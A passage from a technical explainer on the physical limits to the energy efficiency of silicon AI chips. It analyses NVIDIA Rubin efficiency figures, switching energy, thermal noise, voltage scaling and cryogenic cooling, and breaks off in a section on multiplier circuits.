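# How much more energy-efficient silicon AI chips can become before physical limits stop them

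## What energy efficiency means for an AI chip, and where it stands in 2026

A chip's energy efficiency is the amount of computing it does per joule of electricity. For artificial intelligence (AI) chips, that computing is mostly multiplication and addition, and a large data centre can do more than 10^20 such operations per second. Efficiency has risen steeply since the first electronic computers, but it cannot rise indefinitely with present technology. Almost all AI chips use a type of digital silicon circuit called CMOS, in which every operation moves some electric charge and releases some heat. The best-known estimate of the limit, from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), is roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time.

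Estimating how much more efficient AI chips can become requires knowing both the physical limit and the efficiency of present chips, and manufacturers' figures for present chips are easy to misread. Based on published numbers, the efficiency of the same 2026 processor can range from about 1 trillion to nearly 30 trillion operations per joule. The result depends on how many bits are in the numbers it multiplies, which equipment's electricity is included, and whether multiplications the chip skips are counted as operations.

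### Where the energy goes

A transistor is an electrical switch. The voltage on one of its terminals, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) circuits use two kinds of transistor. The n-type conducts when the gate voltage is high, and the p-type conducts when it is low. The simplest CMOS circuit, the inverter, has one p-type transistor between the power supply and the output, and one n-type transistor between the output and ground. A single input drives both gates. A low input raises the output to the supply voltage, which represents a 1, and a high input lowers it to zero volts, which represents a 0. CMOS circuits use most of their energy when they change state, because while the inverter holds its state one of its transistors is always off and only a small leakage current flows from the supply to ground.

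Changing the output takes energy because the wire and the gates at its far end have capacitance, so they must take on charge for the voltage to rise. If the capacitance is C and the supply voltage is V, raising the output draws a charge CV from the supply, which delivers an energy of CV². Half of that energy, ½CV², is stored on the wire and gates, and the other half turns into heat in the transistor that lets the current through. A transistor with less resistance would release the same heat, because it would pass a larger current for a shorter time. When the output later drops to zero, the n-type transistor drains the charge to ground, and the stored half becomes heat too.

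On-chip wires have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, according to Ho and colleagues, so charging one millimetre of wire to 0.65 volts stores only about 4 × 10^-14 joules. But NVIDIA's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second, so its total power reaches hundreds of watts.

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy use for any computer that erases information. Erasing a bit forces it into one fixed state, whatever it held before. Because two possible states become one, the bit's entropy falls, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, after the physicist Rolf Landauer, and is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, close to room temperature. (Ho and colleagues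 give 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is actually the value of kT, the scale of thermal noise, but the error doesn't matter in an order-of-magnitude estimate.) By their figures, a present-day CMOS gate uses between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules per switch, at least 30,000 times the Landauer limit. Reversible computing is exempt from the limit because it avoids erasing information, but ordinary CMOS erases bits all the time.

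### Operations and number formats

Chips store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point form, the binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, some digits, and an exponent that places the point. One multiplication or addition of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, in which an addition follows nearly every multiplication. So as a rule of thumb, each weight (a number learned in training) requires two FLOP every time the network uses it.

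An efficiency figure means little without its number format, because operations on shorter numbers use less energy. The format sets how many bits each number gets. FP16, with 16 bits, can represent about 63,000 distinct values. FP8 has 256 codes, and FP4 has only 16, which usually stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. On their own, values this coarse would ruin most networks. NVIDIA's variant, NVFP4, gives each group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, as Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) explain in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

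A chip's energy efficiency is its speed divided by its power. Manufacturers quote speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s) and power in watts. Because a watt is one joule per second, FLOP/s per watt is the same as FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). A chip that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 1,000 watts achieves 10^12 FLOP/J, so each operation uses a trillionth of a joule. Writing FP4/J, FP8/J or FP16/J instead of FLOP/J also specifies the number format.

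### The Vera Rubin figures

NVIDIA's newest AI processor is the Rubin, a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first made for video games. The main product built on it is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubins and 36 of NVIDIA's Vera general-purpose processors. NVIDIA reports that racks are already running at cloud providers such as Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and CoreWeave.

NVIDIA publishes specifications for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Its rated speed is 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s in FP4, 7 × 10^20 in FP8 and 1.6 × 10^20 in FP16. Dividing each by 10^8 watts gives 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP/J in FP4, 7 × 10^12 in FP8 and 1.6 × 10^12 in FP16.

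The last of these counts more of the power used than Epoch AI's figure for the H100 does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the H100 at up to 1.4 × 10^12 FP16/J in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), dividing by the power of the chip alone, about 700 watts. The 100-megawatt figure allows 2,500 watts for each Rubin, which also has to cover its share of the general-purpose processors, the network, the power conversion and the cooling. Comparing the two figures directly would put the Rubin only 14% ahead after four years, which understates the chip's improvement.

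A fair comparison needs the Rubin's own power, which NVIDIA's specification tables omit. For its performance projections of a four-GPU version, NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts for each Rubin and 700 watts for each chip of the H100's generation, according to the small print of a June 2026 datasheet. At 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16, a Rubin drawing 1,800 watts achieves 2.2 × 10^12 FP16/J, about 1.6 times the H100. Other versions may be rated higher. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gave 2,300 watts, based on unofficial reports, which would reduce the advantage to about 1.2 times.

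The larger gain came from the number format. At 1,800 watts, a Rubin performs 1.9 × 10^13 FP4 operations per joule, about 14 times what the H100 achieves in FP16. Using 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones accounts for a factor of almost 9, and everything else that changed between the two chips accounts for a factor of 1.6. Comparing a new chip's FP4 figure with an old chip's FP16 figure therefore mostly measures the change of format.

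### Chip, rack and site

Much of the electricity that a data centre buys never reaches a chip. In NVIDIA's illustrative budget for a 100-megawatt site, cooling and other facility needs use 20 megawatts, and losses within the racks use 10. Another 10 are wasted while machines fail, restart or save their progress, which leaves 60 megawatts for AI work. A chip-level figure therefore overstates the efficiency of the whole system, and measured efficiency is likely to fall as more of the site is counted.

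Server and rack figures support this. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8*, a server with eight Rubins, draws about 24 kilowatts, or 3,000 watts per GPU. NVIDIA rates the NVL72 rack at 227 kilowatts at full power, or about 3,150 watts per GPU. The table shows the rated speeds divided by each of these power figures.

| What the power figure covers | Watts per GPU | FP16/J (× 10^12) | FP8/J (× 10^12) | FP4/J (× 10^12) |
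|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 700 | 1.4 | – | – |
| Rubin chip, NVIDIA's assumption | 1,800 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 19 |
| Rubin chip, unofficial report | 2,300 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 |
| Eight-GPU Rubin server | 3,000 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 12 |
| Vera Rubin rack at full power | 3,150 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 11 |
| 100 MW site with 40,000 Rubins | 2,500 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 14 |

The last row shows the site as more efficient than the rack, although it should be less efficient because it also has to power a cooling plant. The discrepancy comes from the count of 40,000 GPUs. At 227 kilowatts a rack, that many Rubins would need about 126 megawatts before any cooling, so a 100-megawatt site cannot run them all at full power at once.

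NVIDIA's count depends on a scheme called MaxLPS, in which software moves unused power from some racks to others that need it. It suits inference, the running of a finished model, because inference racks often draw far less power than they are rated for. In tests with the language model DeepSeek-R1, NVIDIA cut the power set aside for each Vera Rubin rack from 136 to 101 kilowatts without losing output. The 400 GPUs per megawatt used in the site table come from what NVIDIA labels an illustrative inference scenario, with testing still in progress. That scenario assumes that the whole site draws only 1.1 times the power of its computing equipment, which is less overhead than in the budget that allows 20 megawatts for it.

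But the site's rated speed is 40,000 times the top speed of one GPU, so its efficiency figure combines the arithmetic of chips running at full speed with the electricity use of chips that are not. If every rack drew its full 227 kilowatts, with the same allowance of 1.1 for the site, 100 megawatts would support about 400 racks, or 28,800 GPUs, and the efficiency would drop to 1.0 × 10^13 FP4/J. The most NVIDIA promises from MaxLPS is 40% more GPUs, which would raise 28,800 to almost exactly 40,000. The lower efficiency figure is cautious, because a rack's power rating is a planning allowance and real workloads may draw less. A site working at full speed probably achieves between 1.0 and 1.4 × 10^13 FP4/J. The range for the chip alone is 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^13, which is better to compare with estimates of the CMOS ceiling, since those cover processors but not pumps and chillers.

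### Peak and achieved speed

These are all peak figures, which assume that every arithmetic unit has data to work on in every clock cycle. In practice, the units often wait for data. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. NVIDIA describes this phase as limited by the memory system. A Rubin can do 35 × 10^15 FP4 operations a second but can read only about 20 × 10^12 bytes, so it needs some 1,750 operations per byte to stay busy. Each byte holds two FP4 weights, and each weight takes part in two operations per token, so a byte provides only four operations per token. The chip must therefore apply each weight it reads to more than 400 tokens at once. It has that many tokens when it trains a model, reads a long prompt or serves many users together, but not when it writes quick replies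 to a few users.

Early measurements suggest how far actual efficiency can fall below the peak. CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1 on a pre-production Vera Rubin rack, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. At a fast 300 tokens per second for each user, Ibarra and colleagues put the output at 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, which takes about 7.4 × 10^10 operations, and it processed about eight prompt tokens for every token it generated. The rack therefore performed roughly 6 × 10^10 operations per joule, about half of one percent of the site's peak FP4 figure. This is close to the worst case, because at slower reply speeds the same hardware serves more users at once and performs far more operations per joule.

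For the same reason, gains in tokens per megawatt are a poor guide to gains in FLOP/J. NVIDIA advertises that Rubin produces ten times more tokens per megawatt than its previous generation, based on a test by CoreWeave. Ibarra and colleagues note that the test compared Rubin with the older machine running 2025 software. Compared with the improved version of that generation running July 2026 software, they find that Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt at reply speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about four times as many near 200. The peak FP4 rate of Rubin's matrix units only doubled. Much of the remaining gain comes from faster memory and better software, neither of which raises the peak rate.

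### Dense and sparse ratings

The Rubin is rated at 35 × 10^15 FP4 FLOP/s for dense computation and 50 × 10^15 with sparsity. In NVIDIA's 2:4 sparsity scheme, the chip treats two numbers in every group of four as zero and skips the multiplications by them, but the sparse rating still includes those multiplications. The dense rating includes only operations the chip carries out, so it is the one to compare with a physical limit on energy per operation. Using the sparse rating would make the 100-megawatt site appear to reach 2 × 10^13 FP4/J, and a single chip at 1,800 watts 2.8 × 10^13 FP4/J.

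It is not yet clear whether users benefit from the higher rating. NVIDIA introduced 2:4 sparsity for weights several chip generations ago, but according to Ibarra and colleagues nobody used it, because it meant pruning the model and training it again. The Rubin applies the scheme to intermediate results while the model runs, which needs no retraining. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues noted that NVIDIA had published no accuracy data for this, and that CoreWeave's test did not seem to use it. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reported that NVIDIA has since shown benchmark results at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on chip design, in which sparse accuracy stays close to dense. These results are encouraging, though NVIDIA selected the tests itself.

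Some comparisons also mix the two kinds of rating. One chart in the June datasheet shows an eight-GPU Rubin server producing ten times as many tokens per megawatt as its predecessor. NVIDIA states in the note beneath the chart that the Rubin server ran sparse FP4 and the older one ran dense FP4.

### Why a ceiling on efficiency matters

The total computing a site can do equals its power multiplied by its running time, its peak FLOP/J and the fraction of that peak it achieves. One gigawatt for 100 days is 8.6 × 10^15 joules, which at 7 × 10^12 FP8 operations per joule is enough for at most 6 × 10^28 operations. Adding chips does not raise that total if there is no power to run them, and many data centre builders are now short of power. NVIDIA now tells its customers to ask how much output they can get from each megawatt instead of how many GPUs will fit in the building.

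While efficiency keeps rising, the same grid connection supports more computing with each generation of chips. Once efficiency stops rising, twice the computing takes twice the electricity, along with more power stations, transmission lines and cooling. Someone who wants a thousand times today's computing and can find ten times today's power needs chips that are a hundred times more efficient, assuming they achieve the same fraction of their peak performance as now. Silicon could meet that need if its efficiency can still improve 200-fold, but would fall short by a factor of five if the limit is 20-fold.

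## The transistor: switching energy, supply voltage and leakage

A transistor's switching energy is its capacitance multiplied by the square of the supply voltage, so reducing it requires lowering one or the other. Capacitance still falls as transistors shrink, but the supply voltage has hardly fallen since the mid-2000s because of the thermal motion of electrons. That motion also sets the minimum energy a reliable switch can use.

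### The energy of one switching cycle

Raising a gate's output from zero to the supply voltage V draws energy CV² from the supply, where C is the output's capacitance. The output stores only half of this energy, because the supply delivers all the charge at a constant V while the output's voltage v rises from zero. The stored energy is the integral of Cv dv from 0 to V, which is ½CV². The supply delivers no energy when the output falls again, so a full cycle uses CV² at any speed.

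The most advanced chips now use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) estimate the gate capacitance of one such transistor at about 64 attofarads (64 × 10^-18 farads), using quantum-mechanical simulations that they did not adjust to fit the device. At 0.7 volts, CV² is 64 × 10^-18 × 0.49, or 31 attojoules (3.1 × 10^-17 joules). The paper gives a range of 30 to 50 attojoules, with the upper end allowing for stray capacitance. Each cycle moves about 280 electrons and uses about 7,600 kT. A single multiplication takes thousands of such switches, and charging the wires between transistors takes additional energy.

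The energy per switch grows with the square of the voltage over a very wide range of conditions. *CryoCMOS RF multiplexer for superconducting qubit control, readout and flux biasing* (2026) reports measurements of this relationship in a chip cooled to a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero.

### Why a reliable switch needs tens of kT

A transistor that is off holds back electrons with an energy barrier. Electrons vary in thermal energy, and the chance that one has enough to cross a barrier of height E is exp(−E/kT). *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law* (2015) sets this chance to one half, the point at which the two states of a switch become indistinguishable, and obtains a minimum height of E = kT ln 2, which equals the Landauer limit. Electrons can also tunnel through a thin barrier. By the same paper's formula, compensating for tunnelling raises the minimum by about 1% if the barrier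 is 5 nanometres wide, and by about a quarter if it is 1 nanometre wide.

Making errors rare takes little extra energy, because the chance of an error falls exponentially as the switching energy rises. Every additional 2.3 kT makes errors ten times rarer. Schrom's *Lower Bound of the Switching Energy* calculates the energy needed for a system of 10 million gates, each with a delay of 4 picoseconds, to make no more than one error a year. That system has about 8 × 10^25 opportunities for error a year. The natural logarithm of that number is about 60, so each switch needs about 60 kT, or 0.25 attojoules.

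Larger systems need only slightly more energy per switch. The requirement rises to 69 kT if each of the H100's 80 billion transistors is treated as a gate, and to 82 kT for one error in five years among 100,000 such chips. The usual design figure is about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules. *The ultimate downscaling limits of FETs* (Mamaluy, Gao and Tierney, 2014) takes this figure from earlier work as the level for error-free operation over a transistor's lifetime. The 18 kT above 82 kT is a safety margin that makes errors tens of millions of times rarer.

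Some published minimums are far lower. Ho and colleagues found estimates between 3 × 10^-20 and 6 × 10^-19 joules per switch, or 7 to 145 kT. At 7 kT, about one switch in 1,400 would go wrong, which no ordinary processor could tolerate. Mamaluy and colleagues point out that neural networks can tolerate some errors and so could run below 100 kT. This seems right for the arithmetic, but less so for the circuits that handle instructions and memory addresses. At 50 kT, a chip the size of the H100 would make about four errors a second, which would hardly affect a neural network. At 25 kT, it would make nearly 3 × 10^11 errors a second. Tolerating errors could therefore reduce the switching energy by a factor of two, perhaps somewhat more, before the errors become overwhelming.

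The 100 kT floor may also be too low for ordinary CMOS, because noise only has to push a node about halfway to the opposite voltage to corrupt a bit. That takes ½C(V/2)², so only one eighth of the switching energy, CV², acts as a barrier against noise. A barrier of 69 kT then requires a switching energy of about 550 kT, or 2.3 attojoules. Today's transistor, at 30 to 50 attojoules, is 75 to 125 times above the 100 kT floor but only 13 to 22 times above this higher one.

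Thermal noise of this kind is already measurable. A capacitance C at temperature T has a random voltage of about √(kT/C), which is 8 millivolts for 64 attofarads. *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits* (Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues, 2026) measured the noise in inverters made with an advanced commercial process and running at about 0.14 volts. Thermal fluctuations made up about 70% of the recorded signal power. The researchers work for Extropic, a company that wants to use such noise for computing. In their model, an inverter balanced between 0 and 1 also amplifies the noise. The gain in noise power grows exponentially with the supply voltage and reaches about ten near 0.16 volts.

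Mamaluy and colleagues predicted in 2014 that transistors would reach the 100 kT floor at gate lengths of about 5 nanometres, which the industry's roadmap implied would happen by 2030. Mamaluy's 2026 figure is still about a hundred times above that floor. It seems much more likely that the roadmap was too optimistic than that the remaining scaling will happen in four years.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

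For about three decades, chipmakers reduced transistor size and voltage together. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues showed that if every dimension of a transistor and its voltage shrink by the same factor κ, the capacitance falls by a factor of κ and the square of the voltage by κ², so the switching energy falls by κ³. Each gate is also κ times faster, and κ² times as many fit in the same area, so the power per square millimetre stays the same. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives about 1.4 as the typical value of κ for one generation. At that value, a new generation cut the energy per switch by a factor of about 2.7 without running any hotter.

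Dennard scaling only works if the threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on, falls along with the supply voltage. A transistor's drive current depends roughly on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold, so lowering only the supply voltage slows the chip down. But lowering the threshold also lowers the barrier that holds back electrons when the transistor is off, so more of them leak through.

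The off-state current is I₀ exp(−Vth/(α kT/q)), where Vth is the threshold voltage, I₀ is a constant and q is the charge of an electron. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts. The factor α measures how well the gate controls the barrier. It is 1 if every millivolt on the gate moves the barrier by a millivolt, and about 1.3 in a typical transistor of that period. The subthreshold swing, the voltage change needed to change the current tenfold, is therefore α(kT/q) ln 10. With α equal to 1 the swing is 60 millivolts at room temperature, and no standard transistor can do better, because the spread of electron energies depends only on temperature. The field calls this limit the Boltzmann tyranny (*Nanoscale Makes a Power Play*, Communications of the ACM). With α at 1.3 the swing is 77 millivolts at room temperature and nearly 100 in a chip at 100°C.

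Leakage didn't matter while threshold voltages were high. The National Research Council puts the historical threshold at about 800 millivolts and says leakage rises tenfold for each 100 millivolts of reduction, so lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts multiplies leakage by 100,000. By the 130- and 90-nanometre generations, in the first half of the 2000s, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power, and thresholds and supply voltages almost stopped falling. Taur (2002) listed the thermal energy of electrons among the fundamental limits and expected power to rise steeply below 100 nanometres.

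Designers now had to balance leakage against switching energy. A higher threshold voltage reduces leakage but slows the gates. Restoring the speed requires a higher supply voltage, which raises the switching energy. The National Research Council estimated that total power at a given speed is lowest when leakage is about 30% of switching power.

With the voltage fixed, switching energy falls only in proportion to capacitance, by a factor of κ per generation instead of the κ³ of Dennard scaling. Over five generations, that is a 5-fold improvement instead of about 160-fold.

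Forecasts from the early 2000s that leakage would soon dominate were wrong. Chipmakers stopped lowering thresholds, and in the 2010s they adopted FinFETs, transistors whose gate wraps around three sides of the channel and controls it better. Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chip of 80 billion transistors at 0.65 volts. Leakage would use 520 watts at 10 nanoamperes per transistor, a figure reported for older designs, but only about 0.01 watts at the level reported for FinFETs of roughly the 10-nanometre generation.

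The second number is what the technology can achieve, but it is probably not a good design target. If leakage were that small, a designer could save switching energy by lowering the threshold and supply voltages together until leakage began to matter again. But each 60 to 100 millivolt reduction in the threshold increases leakage tenfold, and lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.6 volts saves only 27% of the switching energy.

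### The lowest voltage at which logic works

A logic gate has to restore its signal. If the input is slightly off its proper level, the output must be closer to correct, or errors will build up from gate to gate. In an inverter, this requires the gain, the ratio of the change in output voltage to a small change in input voltage, to exceed 1 in magnitude somewhere in the input range.

The gain is easy to calculate for an inverter running below threshold. The current through each transistor grows as exp(Vg/(n kT/q)), where Vg is its gate voltage and n is the swing S divided by its ideal value, (kT/q) ln 10. The current also contains a factor 1 − exp(−Vd/(kT/q)), where Vd is the voltage across the transistor, because some electrons flow back. With input and output both at half the supply voltage, the gain comes out as (exp(V/(2kT/q)) − 1)/n. Setting it to 1 gives the minimum that Swanson and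 Meindl derived:

Vmin = 2(kT/q) ln(1 + S/((kT/q) ln 10))

For the ideal swing of 60 millivolts this is 2 × 26 × ln 2, or about 36 millivolts. A more realistic swing of 80 millivolts raises it to 44. (Ho and colleagues print the formula without the logarithm, which would give 104 millivolts, but the 36 in their text is correct.)

No practical chip could run at 36 millivolts. At that voltage, an ideal transistor carries only four times as much current when on as when off, and Ho and colleagues expect the necessary error correction to cancel the energy savings. Even a gain of 4 requires 83 millivolts. Gharib, Rasheedi and colleagues simulated a ring of seven inverters built from a commercial cell in *Cryogenic Recharacterization of a Commercial 22 nm FD-SOI Foundry Standard-Cell Library* (2026). At 25°C, the lowest supply voltage they tried that kept the ring oscillating was 100 millivolts.

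### The voltage of least energy

Lowering the supply voltage reduces switching energy, but it also slows the gates, so every transistor leaks for longer during each operation. Below some voltage, the extra leakage energy outweighs the savings, so the most efficient voltage is higher than the lowest one at which the chip works.

For a rough estimate, suppose that a clock cycle lasts 30 gate delays and that each gate switches in one cycle out of ten. Each gate then leaks for 300 gate delays between switches. The on-current takes about one gate delay to charge the output, so the ratio of leakage energy to switching energy is about 300 times the ratio of off-current to on-current. Below threshold, the current ratio depends only on the supply voltage and the subthreshold swing.

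With a swing of 80 millivolts, the on-current at 0.3 volts is 5,600 times the off-current, and leakage adds about 5% to the energy. At 0.2 volts the ratio is 316, and leakage nearly doubles the total. At 0.1 volts the ratio is 18, and leakage uses 17 times as much energy as switching. Total energy is lowest at about 0.22 volts, or 0.17 volts with an ideal swing. Ho and colleagues cite a more detailed study by Zhai and colleagues (2005), which found that energy was lowest near 0.2 volts for a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers.

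Energy use rises fairly slowly above the optimal voltage and steeply below it. In the same calculation, running at 0.3 volts takes only 28% more energy than the minimum and is much faster, while running at 0.1 volts takes more than twice the minimum. The optimal voltage is higher for less active circuits, because idle gates still leak. The arithmetic units of an AI chip are busy, so they are better suited to low voltages than most circuits.

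### Why chips still run near 0.7 volts

Chips run at more than twice the 0.2 to 0.3 volts that uses the least energy, mainly because lower voltages make them slower. The table shows the energy of the 64-attofarad transistor, calculated with the CV² formula, and its estimated delay for a threshold of 0.3 volts and α of 1.3. The lower delay assumes electrons always cross the transistor at their top speed, which is closer to the truth in very short transistors. The higher one assumes the current grows with the square of the voltage above threshold, as in older and longer transistors.

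| Supply voltage | Switching energy (aJ) | Switching energy (kT) | Energy reduction from 0.7 V | Delay relative to 0.7 V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | 31 | 7,600 | – | 1 |
| 0.5 V | 16 | 3,900 | 2.0× | 1.4–2.8 |
| 0.4 V | 10 | 2,500 | 3.1× | 2.2–7 |
| 0.3 V | 5.8 | 1,400 | 5.4× | 7–32 |
| 0.2 V | 2.6 | 620 | 12× | 70–240 |

Going from 0.7 to 0.3 volts cuts the switching energy 5.4-fold and makes the chip at least seven times slower. Leakage makes the overall saving smaller. Each operation takes seven times as long at 43% of the voltage, so its leakage energy roughly triples. If leakage was 10% of the total energy at 0.7 volts, the overall saving is only about 2-fold. Raising the threshold voltage would reduce the leakage, but it would slow the chip further.

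AI workloads split easily across many chips, so a data centre could in principle run its chips at a lower voltage and buy more of them to make up for the lost speed, but at recent prices the extra chips would cost far more than the electricity saved. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. Running at 0.3 volts would save at most $2,450 of that electricity and would require more than six extra chips, costing over $190,000. To break even, a chip would have to cost less than about $400. The gap is very large, though it narrows somewhat for a company that has run out of grid power and would pay far more than the market price for each additional watt. A modest reduction to 0.5 or 0.6 volts is much easier to justify.

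Variation between transistors is the other obstacle. No two have exactly the same threshold, and the slowest path limits the clock speed. According to the formula used for the lower delays in the table, a threshold 30 millivolts too high reduces a transistor's current by about 8% at 0.7 volts, but by half at 0.3 volts. Memory cells are especially sensitive because a chip contains so many and nearly all must work. Ho and colleagues also cite an estimate that practical circuits need at least 0.5 volts: 0.2 to keep leakage acceptable and another 0.3 to deliver enough current.

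### Cooling the chip

The swing is proportional to temperature, so cooling a transistor makes it switch more sharply. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the ideal swing is about 15 millivolts instead of 60. Leakage almost vanishes, and the threshold and supply voltages can both come down.

In simulations by Gharib and colleagues, cooling alone barely changed the switching energy. At 0.4 volts, the switching energy of the cells they tested differed by at most 2.1% between 4 kelvin and 25°C. Cooling also raises the threshold voltage. Without correction, gates at 4 kelvin were 7 to 72 times slower than at room temperature, and at 77 kelvin the ring of inverters needed 0.30 volts to keep oscillating instead of 0.10. Applying a voltage underneath the transistors lowers the threshold again, and this made the cold gates slightly faster than warm ones. These results come from device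 models and have not yet been tested by measurements on silicon.

Cooling a chip saves energy overall only if the chip's energy use falls by more than the refrigerator consumes. The least work needed to remove heat Q from a chip at temperature T into surroundings at 300 kelvin is Q(300 − T)/T, which at 77 kelvin is 2.9 joules for every joule of heat. Including the chip's own energy, each joule used at 77 kelvin therefore requires at least 3.9 joules in total. Real refrigerators need more, and *A Comparative Analysis of Low Temperature and Room Temperature Circuit Operation* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) uses a break-even factor of 10.65. If the entire saving came from lowering the voltage, a chip that now runs at 0.7 volts would have to run below 0.21 volts to save energy overall, or below 0.35 volts with a perfect refrigerator.

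Cooling does not lower the thermal floor once the refrigerator's energy is counted. At 77 kelvin, kT is 3.9 times smaller than at room temperature, but even with a perfect refrigerator, the total energy used is 3.9 joules for each joule the chip dissipates, so the two effects cancel exactly. Cooling can only help a chip get closer to the room-temperature floor.

The best case for cold chips comes from Chen and colleagues, who optimised the supply voltage, threshold and transistor sizes of two designs with models of a commercial 14-nanometre process. At equal speed, a small processor used 15 to 23.8 times less power at 77 kelvin than at 85°C, a net gain of 1.4 to 2.2 times after counting the power used for cooling. The second design, a neural-network accelerator, used 22 times less power in the cold when one gate in a thousand switched per cycle. When half the gates switched, it used only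 8 times less, too little to offset the refrigerator's power. The saving shrinks because cooling mostly reduces leakage, which accounts for relatively little of a busy AI chip's power.

Variation in threshold voltage between transistors could eliminate even these gains. The 15-fold figure assumes that these differences shrink in proportion to the thresholds. Chen and colleagues find that if the differences stay as large in millivolts as they are today, the cold processor needs almost twice the power for the same speed, while the warm one needs 17% more.

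Industry figures on whether cooling saves energy overall are mixed. IBM's *High performance nanosheet technology optimized for 77 K* describes gate-all-around transistors that, at 77 kelvin and 0.3 to 0.4 volts, roughly match the performance of room-temperature ones at 0.75 volts. By the CV² formula, this cuts switching energy by a factor of 3.5 to 6, well short of the 10.65 needed to offset the energy used for cooling. At a 2022 panel covered in Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic CMOS Becomes Cool*, Intel's Ravi Pillarisetty put the break-even voltage at about 0.3 volts and said that variation gets worse in the cold. Jamil Kawa of Synopsys, which makes chip design software, reported a 7-fold power saving at 77 kelvin that falls to 4-fold after accounting for cooling. The 4-fold figure is hard to accept for a chip at 77 kelvin, because even a perfect refrigerator would use enough power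 to reduce a 7-fold saving to 1.8-fold.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set a more ambitious goal in its *Low Temperature Logic Technology* programme of improving performance per watt 25-fold at 77 kelvin. With a break-even factor of 10.65, meeting that goal would give a net gain of about 2.3 times, which is worthwhile but small next to the 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate is still possible for CMOS as a whole.

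### Transistors with a steeper swing

A transistor that switched more sharply at room temperature would not need refrigeration. The 60-millivolt limit applies to devices in which electrons pass over an energy barrier, because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross. In a tunnelling transistor, electrons pass through a thin barrier instead, and the gate controls whether there are empty states for them to enter on the other side. The material's band gap, a range of energies that electrons cannot have, blocks the most energetic electrons, so the current can fall more than tenfold for each 60-millivolt change in gate voltage.

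The difficulty has been getting enough current through the barrier to switch quickly. MIT EECS's *Nanoscale transistors could enable more efficient electronics* describes tunnelling transistors a few nanometres across, with an extremely thin barrier, that combine a high current with a swing below silicon's limit. According to Electronics Online's *Nanoscale transistors could enable more efficient electronics*, these transistors performed about 20 times better than similar devices. But a one-nanometre difference can change how a transistor behaves, and the researchers are still working on making them uniform across a chip. Variation is already a main obstacle to running ordinary transistors at low voltage, so it may be a harder problem to solve than the swing.

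Negative-capacitance transistors add a layer of ferroelectric material, which has a built-in electric polarisation, to the gate. In the right conditions the layer amplifies the gate voltage, so a one-millivolt change on the gate moves the barrier by more than a millivolt. Ho and colleagues leave ferroelectric designs out of their estimate of the CMOS ceiling because these designs rely on different physics, so a practical version could in principle exceed that ceiling.

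Mamaluy and colleagues give the example of a tunnelling transistor that runs at 0.1 volts where CMOS would need 0.5, which cuts the switching energy 25-fold, or 49-fold compared with today's 0.7 volts. Thermal noise would then become the main problem. At 0.1 volts, a node of 64 attofarads uses 0.64 attojoules per cycle, or about 155 kT, which is above the usual floor. But half the supply voltage is then only six times the typical noise voltage of 8 millivolts, and a chip with billions of such nodes would make errors constantly. Adding capacitance lowers the noise voltage, and the wires attached to a node supply some. At 300 attofarads, the energy barrier against noise rises to about 90 kT, enough for reliable operation, and the energy per cycle rises to 3 attojoules. Even with transistors that switched more sharply, such a chip could not reduce its voltage or capacitance much further at room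 temperature.

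## Arithmetic: number formats and circuit overhead

The energy of an operation is the energy per switch multiplied by the number of switches, plus the energy used by the wires between them. Capacitance and voltage set the energy per switch. The number of switches depends on how many bits each value has and how much circuitry surrounds the arithmetic. Over the past decade, chip designers gained far more efficiency by reducing the switches per operation than by improving the transistor, and much of that gain came from shortening values from 32 bits to 4.

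### A minimal multiplier

Binary multiplication works like long multiplication. To multiply two 4-bit numbers, a circuit first multiplies each bit of one by each bit of the other. The product of two bits is 1 only if both are 1, so an AND gate can do each of these 16 steps. The circuit then adds the results column by column to get an 8-bit product. A full adder takes three bits and returns two, a sum and a carry, so each one reduces the number of bits by one. Going from 16 bits to 8 therefore takes eight full adders. The circuit also uses four half adders, which take two bits and return two.

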